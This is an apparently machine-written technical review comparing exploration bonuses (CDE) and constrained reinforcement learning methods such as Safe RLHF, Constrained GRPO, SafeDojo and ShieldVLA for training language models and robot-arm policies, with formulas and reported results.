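Language models can learn mathematics from a program that checks their final answers and rewards the correct ones. They often settle too early on a narrow range of solutions. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), therefore add a bonus for answers that the model itself considers unlikely. For a question $q$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$, the bonus is

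$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $o_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, $B$ is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.6, it is about 0.5.

A model could collect this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

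$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right).$$

They set $\kappa$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 1, and lower the weight $\omega$ during training. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so with $\omega = 1$ the bonus can add at most a third:

| | Confident answer ($B = 0.1$) | Surprising answer ($B = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.67 |

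The model is rewarded most for correct answers it was unlikely to give and penalized most for confident mistakes. A policy entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because the entropy at each step is the same whichever token the model picks.

Dai and colleagues tested the bonus with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, without a critic to predict rewards.

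Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the cap. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four with a total reward of −0.90 and four with −0.67. Their scores are −1 and +1, the same as if four had been wrong and four correct without a bonus. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the bonus alone determines which of them become more likely, however small it is.

### Disagreement between critics

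The second bonus in *CDE* is for algorithms that have a critic. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads, train each on a random share $\zeta$ of the data, and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. They again cap the bonus, this time at a third of the magnitude of the estimated advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average).

They prove that in problems with linear structure, this bonus approaches a multiple of a count-based bonus. The multiple contains the factor $\sqrt{(1-\zeta)/\zeta}$, which is zero when $\zeta = 1$, meaning that every head trains on all the data. The main runs with two and four heads used $\zeta = 1$, so the theorem doesn't explain the bonus in those runs. The heads must have disagreed for some other reason, such as different starting weights. The measured bonus still fell steadily during training, as a count-based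 bonus would.

The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. With GRPO, the perplexity bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with a critic, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 47.7% with the perplexity bonus and to 48.6% with 16 heads. Two heads made almost no difference. The gains were modest even where the bonus helped. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, the perplexity bonus added 2.5 points to GRPO's accuracy, or less than one extra problem per year's competition.

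The schedule for the bonus weight $\omega$ mattered as much as the bonus itself. A constant weight gave 48.2% accuracy, no better than training without a bonus. Lowering the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the curve, and keeping it high before dropping it abruptly gave 50.6%. With either bonus, accuracy rose more slowly at first than with the standard algorithms but was higher later. These results all concern mathematical accuracy. The cap limits the bonus relative to the task reward, and the objective includes no measure of harm.

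### Multipliers in language-model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of a tuned multiplier in language-model training. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human judgements, and raised or lowered the weight on harm according to the average harm score. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. It also tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same training to models that also process images.

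*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multiplier to GRPO. The obvious method, subtracting the weighted cost from the reward and then normalising the result within each group, makes the multiplier lose its intended meaning. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the costs have one of 0.1, and the two are unrelated, a multiplier of 1 gives cost only a fifth of the influence of reward. This ratio changes whenever either spread changes.

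Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and cost separately and combine the results. In its simplest form, the score of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the group's averages and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviations. A multiplier of 1 now gives reward and cost equal influence, much as Stooke and colleagues' rescaling of gradients does.

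Girgis and colleagues trained a model to follow three driving rules, aiming for 99% compliance in a simulated test. The model stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of ordinary scenes before this training, 88.7% after training with joint normalisation, and 92.8% after training with separate normalisation, so both versions missed the target. PPO with a multiplier avoided collisions better than either version, with 98.6% compliance compared with about 95.6%, but it made less progress along the route.

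Joint normalisation is sometimes the more cautious choice. In a grid world with lava, it drove violations almost to zero early in training, although the budget allowed 1%. Separate normalisation let the agent use that budget.

Constraints can also protect answer quality. On school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model then answered 88.7% of the problems correctly with separate normalisation and 73.1% with joint normalisation.

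With separate normalisation, if every attempt in a group has the same cost, all the cost scores are zero, and raising the multiplier has no effect on that group. If the costs differ only slightly, normalisation magnifies the difference, whether the attempts are all fairly safe or all dangerous.

### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* builds on Girgis and colleagues' method to train VLAs that control robot arms. It starts from a model trained on collision-free demonstrations and samples 16 action sequences for each instruction and starting image. A video model predicts what the camera would show, eight control steps at a time. One network then scores the predicted images for task success, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

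The safety cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long sequence doesn't dilute the cost of a brief collision. If contact is certain in 16 of 240 steps and there is none in the rest, this measure gives 1, while the average over all steps would be 0.07. The algorithm combines this cost with the reward as Girgis and colleagues do, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05 for the multiplier.

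The multiplier's starting value matters a great deal, because training makes only 20 to 100 policy updates and the multiplier has little time to adapt. It can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40 updates. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 38% of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. In a separate comparison on that task, freezing the multiplier at 0.3 lowered this rate only from 48% to 46%.

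*SafeDojo* compares its method with, among others, the starting model, a barrier filter called AEGIS that corrects the starting model's actions, and SafeVLA, which trains with a cost constraint but without a learned video model. The table covers 16 simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object. The collision-free column is the average of the published figures for the individual tasks:

| Method | Task success | Collision-free episodes | Success without collision |
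|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA comes mainly from completing more tasks, since the two collided about equally often. AEGIS avoided the most collisions but often failed the task. In layouts that the models had not trained on, where the obstacles stood further away along the robot's path, SafeDojo and SafeVLA succeeded without collision at nearly the same rate (49.6% and 49.5%).

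The difference was larger on real robot arms. Over five tasks with ten attempts each, SafeDojo succeeded without touching the obstacle in 70% of attempts, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, as *SafeDojo* acknowledges.

*SafeDojo* trained its video model and safety network on 750 simulated collision recordings for each group of four tasks. Policy training required no more collisions, so no real robot had to collide to provide training data. By comparison, training one SafeVLA model took 4,282 unsafe episodes in simulation. However, *SafeDojo*'s constraint applies only to predicted costs. At one selected checkpoint, the predicted cost averaged 0.101, within the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

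### What does not carry over to text

A robot can count how often it returns to the same doorway, but a language model never returns to an earlier state within an answer because its text grows with every token. Two long answers are also almost never identical. Dai, Song and colleagues tried counting similar answers instead. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and gave a bonus for answers in rarely visited cells. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

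There are other ways to measure novelty in text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes plain counting as unsuited to such large decision spaces and builds its bonus from the model's hidden states. *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between numerical representations of sentences. *Count Counts* (2025) uses counts, but estimates them with a neural network. It discards isolated spikes in the bonus and scales down the remaining values so they don't outweigh the task reward.

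Perplexity can't replace the safety margin that OptPess-LP adds to its cost estimates, because a model may write a harmful answer fluently and confidently.

When a language model writes a single answer, the next state is the old text plus the new token. An algorithm like ActSafe therefore has no unknown dynamics to learn, unlike with a VLA that moves physical objects. The remaining uncertainty is whether the text is harmful, which training relies on a learned judge to assess.

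The cost model in *Safe RLHF* was trained on responses that people had checked for 14 kinds of harm. It classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but about 85% in the next two. Like any learned cost model, it may misclassify kinds of harm that were not in its training data.

The judge gives harmless responses negative scores and harmful ones positive scores, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average cost. For example, nine responses with a score of −1 and one with a score of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. In an ordinary CMDP, costs are non-negative, so a limit of zero would rule out the harmful response.

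Dai, Pan and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but applied it to the average instead because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is difficult with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces this average constraint with one that must hold with high confidence.

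None of these projects starts from a certified safe set. The language model in *Safe RLHF* initially gave harmful responses to more than half of the test prompts, and SafeDojo's starting model collided in more than a third of the simulated episodes above. A language model that refuses every request comes closest to a safe prior policy, but it is useless, and *Safe RLHF* treats such refusals as a failure of helpfulness.

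### No joint method found

A brief search in October 2026 found no published method for language models or VLAs that combines an exploration bonus with either a cost constraint or an action shield, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. *CDE* has an exploration bonus but no safety cost, while SafeDojo has a safety cost but no exploration bonus.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) is the closest method to a shield that the search found, although it controls what the policy learns instead of blocking actions. It trains a critic on camera images to estimate where a robot can still stay safe. Inside that region, training maximises the task reward, and near unsafe states it teaches the robot to recover. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised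 the task success rate by 0.13.
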